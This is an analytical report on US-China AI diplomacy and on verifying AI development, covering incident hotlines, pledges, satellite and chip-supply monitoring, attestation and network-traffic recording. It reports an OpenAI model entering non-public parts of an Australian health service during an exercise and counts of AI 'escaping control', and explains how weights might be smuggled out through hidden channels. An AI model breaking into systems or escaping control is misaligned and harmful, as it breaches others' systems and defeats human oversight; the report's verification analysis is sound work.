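The threshold for reporting AI incidents is hard to set because they are so common. According to Huxiu, the British research group CLTR counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026 alone. If each side reported every such case, officials would soon stop reading the alerts. If the threshold were very high, the channel might never be used, and nobody would know whether it worked. For some incidents, it is also unclear whether they should be reported. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public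 parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. The incident affected neither China nor the American government, but officials in Beijing might reasonably want to know that an American model had broken into a foreign government's system.

In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. This was easier than agreeing on AI warnings because both knew what a detonation was. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks begin by defining a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. It also called for a reporting deadline, a list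 of the information to share and consequences for failing to report. Huxiu adds that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A government may refuse a call because it is angry, has not decided what to say, or fears that answering would look weak. AI incidents are likely to happen at such moments. The two sides could make refusals less likely by sending routine test messages, so that answering becomes a habit rather than a political decision.

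### What an alert proves and what silence leaves open

An alert comes from the country that may be at fault, and governments seldom admit to accidents that did not happen, so the recipient can be fairly confident that something went wrong. The recipient should be less sure of the cause, because a government that had ordered a cyber-attack could also blame a runaway AI agent. A false story is harder to maintain if the alert gives the time of the intrusion and the accounts the agent used, because the recipient can compare these details with its own network records.

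Governments may be least willing to send the most informative alerts. If an unannounced model escaped control, a full report would reveal that the model existed. A government that had promised to announce its training runs would then have to either hide the accident or admit that it had broken its promise.

Silence is much harder to interpret. Imagine 100 months, in 20 of which a serious incident occurs. The developers notice 12 of these incidents, and their government reports 6. The other side therefore hears nothing in 94 months:

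- In 80 of them, nothing happened.
- In 8, something happened and nobody noticed.
- In 6, the government knew and chose not to tell.

These 94 months look the same from abroad. A month without a reported incident lowers the estimated chance that one occurred only from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent. Even if the government reported every incident it knew about, the chance in such a month would still be 9 per cent, because some incidents go unnoticed.

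Outside evidence can sometimes reveal an incident that a government has not disclosed. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers may also leave traces abroad, and its victims can check whether an alert arrived, but a model that gets out of control inside its developer's data centre may leave none.

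The channel is therefore of little use for verification. An alert can support or contradict a particular declaration, but the absence of alerts does not show that a declaration is complete. The channel is also used only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The channel's main value is in preventing a war over an accident, for which a prompt and roughly accurate message may be enough.

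### The matching pledges of 1991

The reported understanding on military AI is a pledge that each side would carry out on its own. The largest precedent is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which covered tactical nuclear weapons in general, including those on surface ships. Tactical nuclear weapons are mostly shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced what the United States would do and invited the Soviet Union to match it. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

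| Weapons | American pledge | Soviet and Russian pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missiles on land | Destroy all the nuclear warheads | Destroy all the nuclear warheads, and nuclear mines as well |
| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines | Remove them all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove them all, destroy a third and store the rest |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert |

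The speed was remarkable, given that the treaty on long-range weapons the two countries signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons stationed in the other former Soviet republics, and that July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its own from ships and from land bases abroad. The United States dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003.

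Outsiders never fully confirmed that Russia kept its side of the bargain. They could tell that weapons had left Ukraine or Belarus, because those countries' governments also wanted to know, but not how many warheads Russia then destroyed and how many it stored. Russian officials later said they had cut their tactical weapons by three-quarters, but Russia had never published the starting figure, and outside estimates for 1991 ranged from about 15,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. A three-quarters cut could have left between about 3,750 and 5,500. In 2004 a senior American official complained that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

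Both governments also had strong reasons of their own to act. Moscow was losing control of the republics where many of the weapons were based, and Washington feared that some would go missing. American nuclear artillery in West Germany had been meant to counter a Soviet invasion that nobody expected any more. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions may likewise suit both sides, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war.

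### The case against cheap talk, and the reply

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. A government that means to keep humans in charge of its weapons will say so, but so will most likely one that doesn't, because it wants its rival to hold back. The statement should therefore hardly change anyone's mind about what the government intends. This objection applies to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding and to Xi's sentence about human control.

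China's attendance at the talks is slightly better evidence. In 2024 its delegation wanted concessions on chips. In September 2026 China came even though Washington had excluded chip controls and, according to Huxiu, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies that month of copying American models by distillation. A government interested only in chips would have had less reason to attend. But the AI talks were part of tariff negotiations that mattered to both economies, so China may have agreed to discuss AI to protect the rest of the negotiations.

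Defenders of talks can reply that statements are sometimes informative even when lying carries no direct penalty. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically that such statements can convey information when the two parties want partly the same thing, and that the statements become vaguer as their interests diverge. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have no reason to lie about which office answers the telephone at night, but they have strong reasons to lie about a secret programme.

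Talks can also expose misunderstandings that neither side knew about. After Geneva, each government at least knew that the other had expected a different meeting. The competing names chosen in September could cause a similar misunderstanding. If American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, they might not report an error by an ordinary chatbot, such as the one that misjudged the Chinese ship. Chinese officials, whose text uses the term "AI", could regard that as a broken promise. A short conversation could settle in advance which systems are covered.

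The strongest part of the reply is that agreed definitions make later evidence of cheating more informative. Suppose two governments promise to announce every large training run, and one thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is cheating. It then learns of a run that its rival never announced. If the two sides had never defined a training run, an honest rival might have left it out because, for instance, it was retraining an existing model. Say that an honest rival would leave out such a run 40 per cent of the time and a cheating one 80 per cent. The discovery then doubles the odds of cheating and raises the suspicion to 33 per cent. If the two sides had agreed that retraining counts, an honest rival would leave out such a run perhaps 5 per cent of the time, and a cheating one still 80 per cent. The same discovery would then multiply the odds by 16 and raise the suspicion to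 80 per cent.

The conversation about definitions would have turned a later ambiguous discovery into a serious one, and protected an honest government from being accused over a difference in vocabulary. It would have revealed nothing about the rival's conduct at the time, so its benefit depends on getting evidence from elsewhere. It also depends on both sides being specific. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement in September as one page long and light on details.

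### When a pledge becomes costly

A pledge carries more weight when a government that intended to break it would have been unwilling to make it. The condition is:

cost to an honest state < value of being believed < cost to a cheating state

Suppose, for example, that being believed is worth 10 units to a government, whether it is honest or planning a secret training run. Both kinds of government would make a public promise, because they lose nothing by making it. If they must instead give up a data centre, the honest government loses ordinary computing business worth 3 units, while the one that needed the building for a secret run loses 15. Only the honest government would accept, so its acceptance is good evidence that it has no such plans. This depends on the difference between the two losses. If both governments lost 3 units, the cheat would accept too, and if both lost 15, neither would.

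The political scientist James Fearon argued that a government can make a signal costly either by sinking costs, which means accepting a loss now whatever happens later, or by tying its hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. Dismantling the American nuclear artillery shells was a sunk cost, although a modest one, since the army had little further use for them. It was also hard to reverse, because the only American plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads had stopped production in 1989. The naval weapons that went into storage could have been returned to ships much more easily, but in 1994 the United States decided to remove its surface ships' ability to carry nuclear weapons. Even that did not bind the country permanently, and in the 2020s Congress funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

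Leaders can make a promise harder to break by stating it publicly, precisely and in their own name, so that breaking it would embarrass them before their own citizens and allies. By this measure, the Shenzhen understanding is weak on the Chinese side. An American official described it on American television, but China's account leaves it out, so Beijing could later deny having made the promise without contradicting its own published text. If both governments published the same sentence, going back on it would embarrass both of them more, but publication would not by itself let anyone check whether they were keeping the promise.

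Domestic law constrains a government more, at least where courts are independent. Either country could require its AI companies to report serious incidents, punish those that don't and protect employees who speak up. Officials who wanted to hide an accident would then need many people to break the law with them. Such laws would also partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences, which a telephone line alone cannot provide.

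Many promises about AI are easy to reverse. A company can restart a paused training run if it has kept the data and the chips, and a software update can remove the requirement that a human approve an attack. The physical parts of an AI programme are slower to replace. A country that dismantled a large data centre or sent its chips abroad would need months or years to recover, which would give its rival some time to respond. But these steps only build confidence if the rival can see that they have happened and that no replacement is being built elsewhere.

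## Watching another country's AI build-up from outside

Unilateral monitoring means observing a rival state without its cooperation. Methods include satellite photographs, customs records, intercepted messages and information from employees. If a rival says it has dismantled a data centre, a government can use these methods to check the claim and look for a replacement. It can often learn where a rival has large amounts of computing power and roughly how much, but seldom what the chips are being used for.

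| Signal | What it measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, progress of construction | Analysts have to guess which chips are inside |
| Thermal images | Whether a site gives off heat day and night | Coarse images, cloud, other industry |
| Power supply | The most chips a site could run | Other steady users of electricity, private generators |
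| Chip production | The most chips a country could have made | Unknown supplies of parts |
| Sales and customs records | Chips that crossed the border openly | Smuggling and chips rented abroad |
| Company accounts | Spending on chips | Guesswork about who bought which chips |
| Hiring | Where skilled people work | People also move for ordinary reasons |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Plans and purposes | Deception |
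| Whistleblowers | Plans and purposes | False tips, and silence out of fear |

### Reading a data centre from above

AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment outside the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that in satellite images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can usually pick out cooling towers, rows of backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so private researchers can also do this work.

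Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how the research group turns such images into numbers. Its analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures the analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

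Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

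The same methods work in China, but with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing land in October 2023. The analysts concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because coloured smears on some of the cooling fans in a satellite image suggested that they were turning. In March 2026, there was water vapour above some of that building's towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not yet count it as operational. By August 2026, they counted three working buildings with 170 megawatts of IT power and as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, older chips that researchers use as a unit of compute.

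The analysts had no satellite images of the chips, so they inferred the type from company disclosures and from what Huawei had available. They also used a reported figure of about 76 per cent for how full the area's server racks were. If Huawei or local officials had published false figures, the estimate of compute could be wrong even though the buildings and cooling towers were there.

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show chips inside a building, but defends them as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee found mismatches between what companies had announced and what was visible at the sites.

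Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which image-sorting software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state tried seriously to hide a facility, the survey would not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

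Thermal images can help show whether a finished building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for sites that stay at nearly the same temperature throughout the day, because their chips run constantly. The Landsat-8 satellite has thermal pixels 100 metres wide, and cloud often blocks its view (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, takes images at 3.5-metre resolution by day and night.

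Substations and power lines give another rough limit on a site's size. Electricity bills would be more precise, but the local utility would have to hand them over. Even then, a steady demand for power could come from something other than AI, such as cryptocurrency mining. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

### From operations to megawatts

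How visible a training run is depends on how much hardware it needs. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the European reporting threshold, that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10²⁷ ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 might manage in training, the developer needs:

1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 290,000 chips

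The run draws about 405 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. That is more than twice Horinger's present capacity, and a single site of that size would be very hard to miss.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, AI chips designed for Google, with the combined compute of 2 million H100s. On average, each TPU therefore matched 2.5 H100s and could perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second if developers use the same share of its capacity. The run would need only 116,000 of them. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and other IT equipment adds 74 per cent, as Epoch AI typically assumes, the total is about 200 megawatts, half the original figure.

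| Chips | Length of run | Sites | Number of chips | Total power | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 days | 1 | 290,000 | 405 MW | 405 MW |
| 2026 chip | 100 days | 1 | 116,000 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 2026 chip | 200 days | 1 | 58,000 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 2026 chip | 200 days | 10 | 58,000 | 100 MW | 10 MW |

The last case is at the limit of what the software in the image test could recognise. It also somewhat understates the developer's difficulties, because distant sites must exchange large amounts of data, which slows the work or requires more chips. But *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so ten more of that size would not stand out.

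The run would be easier to spot if it used Huawei's chips. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of compute, so finishing the run in 100 days there would take about 600 megawatts. The site as it stood in August 2026 would need almost a year, even if the chips ran at their rated speed.

These figures also change from year to year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same run would need only a quarter of the power after three years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's compute will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power grows only from 237 to 395 megawatts. A foreign observer who tracked only power would see an increase of two-thirds and miss that compute had more than quadrupled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a similar pattern among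 the largest sites, where the record for compute doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Any limit in megawatts would therefore allow larger training runs each year.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory used in leading AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Analysts can use these bottlenecks to estimate the most chips a country could produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

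Company accounts help show who bought the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) explains how researchers use analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, then compare the results with each company's capital spending. Errors in these calculations can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100s, enough for three of the 100-day runs described above.

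ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed public count of China's AI compute. It adds up four sources of chips, all measured in H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
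| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently, started instead from how much compute China's AI industry needs for its workloads and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both analysts relied on a lot of guesswork, and the first was confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

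The range matters more here than the central estimate because it is 3 million H100s wide. The 100-day run needs 290,000, so the estimate is consistent with China either having or lacking the chips for ten such runs at once. A count this rough could show whether China had the capacity for a large training programme, but not that a declaration of its chips was complete.

China's official compute figure is hard to compare with outside estimates because it is unclear which operations it counts. A reader of the article pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That equals about 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, as ChinaTalk does, or 1.6 million if they counted more precise 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China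 equal about 1.8 million H100s, so the official figure could be close to that estimate or less than half of it. Two governments would need to agree on the unit before comparing numbers.

Watching China from outside is also harder than watching the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese AI computing systems as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and coverage is limited. Epoch AI estimates that its database, mostly of American sites, covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent.

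### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States bans the sale of many advanced chips to China, so some buyers get them through intermediaries. US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear where the others went.

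Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses such cases to estimate the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains and corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second starts with the Chinese grey market and multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so the paper allows for a detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent.

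One new case can change an estimate of smuggling considerably. ChinaTalk's modeled estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100s to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case.

Customs records provide a partial check because the exporting and importing countries each keep their own, which can be compared. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although countries also differ in how they record goods in transit.

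Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. Such rentals are generally legal under American export rules. A satellite photograph of the building in Japan would not show that the customer was Chinese, and a count of chips in China would omit the rented ones.

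The US government could narrow this gap without China's help by requiring cloud companies to report who rents their chips, as ChinaTalk recommends. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute served Chinese firms.

### People who know

Someone inside an AI project may know what its chips are for. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI development, chip design or chip production. If many of them stopped publishing or left their jobs around the same time, a foreign government might suspect a secret project. But researchers also leave to start companies, and a company can move its staff to secret work without hiring anyone.

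Intelligence agencies can also recruit agents, intercept messages and follow payments, though outsiders cannot judge how well these secret methods work. An agency that accuses a rival on the basis of an intercepted message may have to choose between convincing other governments and protecting its source. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' statements and documents may reveal an undeclared site.

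Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose without any foreign agency having to recruit them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes would probably work well. Much depends on how many people know the secret. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 39 per cent. With 50 people it is only 5 per cent. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they are not, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fear the same punishment. Exposure is also less likely in China than in the United States, as it is for false company reports. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign government about a secret project would risk prosecution for espionage,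 so the absence of leaks from China is weaker evidence that no such project exists.

A tip can also be mistaken, or a rival may have planted it. It is most useful when it includes details others can check, such as the address of a building or the name of a supplier. Analysts can then order satellite images of one site instead of searching a whole province.

### Capacity is not use

Huawei could use the chips at Horinger to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and the cooling towers would look much the same. The chips could also be doing military work. A country needs big data centres for its ordinary AI industry about as much whether it keeps or breaks its promise to announce large training runs, so finding one should hardly change another government's suspicion that the promise is being broken.

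Even in the United States, outsiders often do not know who uses a data centre. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as "speculative". Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute leading developers devote to research, training and serving customers. These estimates cover whole companies, so they would not show which building hosted a particular run. Detailed power readings might help distinguish training from other work, but the operator would have to let someone install the meters.

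Outside monitoring gives a government more warning of new data centres than of new training runs. The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation, so foreign analysts had plenty of time to notice that China was adding capacity. But a company that already has enough chips can reassign them from customers to a training run without building anything. Outside monitoring would therefore work much better for checking a promise not to build data centres above a certain size than for checking a promise to announce training runs.

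### Monitoring and targeting

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign AI compute. The agencies would combine intercepted communications and human sources with satellite and infrared images and chip supply chain records to find out where competitors have large quantities of chips and how they use them. The institute compares this to how US intelligence tracks nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

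The think tank gives two reasons. First, checks inside declared data centres are of little use if a rival has large undeclared ones. Second, governments or companies may need to make a deal on AI before better verification technology is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the verification. Both reasons are sound, but the second would require difficult work from the agencies. They have established methods for finding large buildings, but learning what the chips inside are doing would depend on spies, intercepts or informants, and so partly on luck.

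Better surveillance would also make it easier to attack data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Teague and colleagues note that such deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's compute. An agency that maps a data centre's substations and cooling plant to estimate its capacity also learns what a saboteur would need to destroy.

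For the largest sites, the added danger is modest because Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of them. More detailed knowledge is more dangerous. If an agency learned that a major training run was nearly complete, its government would know when an attack would destroy the most work, and might feel pressure to act before the run finished. A state that feared such an attack would have good reason to hide its data centres even if it was keeping its promises, and its rival could easily mistake the secrecy for cheating.

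Beijing would also have reason to doubt that Washington wanted the information only for verification. The Institute for Progress recommends in the same report that the United States tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend its lead in AI. Better records of where China gets its chips would also help Washington tighten those controls.

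## Technical checks inside data centres

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but a rival needs equipment inside the building to learn what the chips are calculating, and the owner must consent to that. Owners can consent without a treaty. A chip maker, for example, could make monitoring a condition of sale. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US government could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. A government could also require monitoring equipment in domestic data centres by law. Two governments or two companies could host each other's devices for as long as both wanted to.

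The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check on AI developers: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, reports from the hardware and protection for whistleblowers. A country could introduce all four at home, but they would reassure a rival only if it received the results and had some reason to believe them, which depends heavily on who built the measuring equipment. A data centre owner who agreed to inspections by contract can also withdraw when the contract ends, whereas a treaty can give inspectors a lasting right of entry.

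### From one design to six layers

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early design for checking training runs. Each chip occasionally stores a record of the model weights in its memory, and the operator keeps enough information about every training run to explain those records. Inspectors read the records from a sample of chips and ask the operator which declared run produced them. They can test the answer by re-running short stretches of the training. The design also requires tracking chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of uncounted chips.

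Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed a broader scheme with six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, recorders on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Interviewers would look for contradictions between accounts from people who worked on the same project. The interviews are simple to organise, but nobody knows how well they would work against staff who had rehearsed their answers.

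The layers are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to get past all of them. If each of the three technical layers missed a certain breach 30 per cent of the time, and the misses were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. A shared weakness, such as a corrupt guard, would raise that figure. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. The layers based on people could start with little preparation.

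The technical methods differ in what they measure and whom the checking side has to trust.

| Method | What goes in | What the checking side receives | Whom or what it must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and location checks | Serial numbers, signal delays | A count and a rough position | Its inspectors, or a secret key in the chip | Counting is possible now, but location checks need better protection against tampering |
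| Attestation | Measurements of the software and model | A signed report | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but unsuited to the largest models |
| Network recording | Traffic through a cable | Short fingerprints of the traffic | Its own recorder and the building's security | Bench tests and a pilot |
| Independent sensors | Power use and other physical signals | A rough idea of the type and amount of work | Its own sensor and how it is wired | Early research |
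| Re-running | Code, data and recorded results | Match or mismatch | Its own computer in a sealed room | A pilot for running models, with training further behind |

### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check is for inspectors to compare the operator's list of chips with what is in the racks. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's 2024 paper by MIRI, a research institute that warns against building powerful AI, says inspectors could also look for tampering and install cameras. None of this needs new technology, so states could begin almost immediately if they let inspectors in.

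A chip could also report its location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

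The weak point is the key, which MIRI warns a well-resourced attacker could extract from current chips and use to fake the location. Even a genuine reply reveals only where the chip is. It could confirm that a chip sold to a Japanese cloud company had stayed in Japan, but it would not show whether a Chinese company was renting it.

### Signed reports from the chips

Attestation means that a chip or server produces a cryptographically signed report about its identity or the work it did. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from files and used to identify them. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

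When a server starts up, its security hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a key the manufacturer installed. The verifier confirms the signature using information the manufacturer has published, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, explains that such systems can already prove that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has altered the code.

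If attested servers reported the same hash during testing and when serving customers, the testers would know that these servers ran the model they had tested. This would make it harder for a developer to give testers one model and customers another. Companies also have commercial reasons to want this, since it helps protect them against tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

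Rival states would find these reports harder to believe. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the checking side has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Current systems also give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip, which the operator always has. They usually do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

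Inspecting the chips more closely may not be enough. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, gives the example of a hidden flaw that researchers created by changing the chemical impurities in a chip during production. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the flaw was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The United States would therefore have little reason to accept a signature from a Huawei chip, and China has similar doubts about Nvidia's.

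Attestation also depends on the inventory, because each report covers only one server and the checking side needs to know how many reports to expect.

### Recording the traffic

Network recording avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing recorders where data enters and leaves a data centre. The process works as follows:

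1. A glass splitter in the cable copies the light signal without any electronics.
2. A recorder calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the checking side.
3. The operator receives a copy of everything the recorder sends, and recalculates the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them.
4. The operator stores the original traffic.
5. Later, the checking side picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must then enter the matching traffic into a sealed computer room in the data centre, where each side's own computer examines it.

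The hashes commit the operator to a record before anyone chooses which parts to examine. If the operator later changes or deletes a selected part, it will not match its hash. Both sides have to inspect the splitters, but these are only pieces of glass, and a microscope can show whether anyone has altered them.

An operator might hide information in the timing of the traffic or in parts of a message that normally carry nothing important. The proposed device prevents this by resending the traffic with new timing and random values. Neither side can choose the random values, so each first commits to a secret number, and the device combines the two numbers after both sides reveal them.

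This design is meant to stop a model trained in an undeclared run from leaving the data centre. It does not prevent the run itself, or stop a developer from using the model inside the building. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, takes up 3.2 terabytes. Copying it out through a hidden channel would take about 800 years at 1,000 bits a second, but only ten months at a million bits a second. The design also depends on physical security, because a single unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat it.

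Recorders on the links between the chips would provide more direct evidence of training. But these links carry far more data than ordinary links do, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists the use of splitters on them among the unresolved questions. Many of the parts for recording ordinary links are already on the market. Stock exchanges, including Germany's, use similar recorders to process traffic at very high speeds.

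In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering firm Amodo tested how fast ordinary computers can do the hashing. A modern data-centre link carries 400 gigabits a second, which can mean 595 million packets a second if every packet is as small as possible. Using the two fastest types of hash, a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a full link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were of the smallest size. A more compact network processor from Nvidia levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second.

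The hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets do not get the same one by accident. The expected number of packets before the first such match is:

√(π × N ÷ 2)

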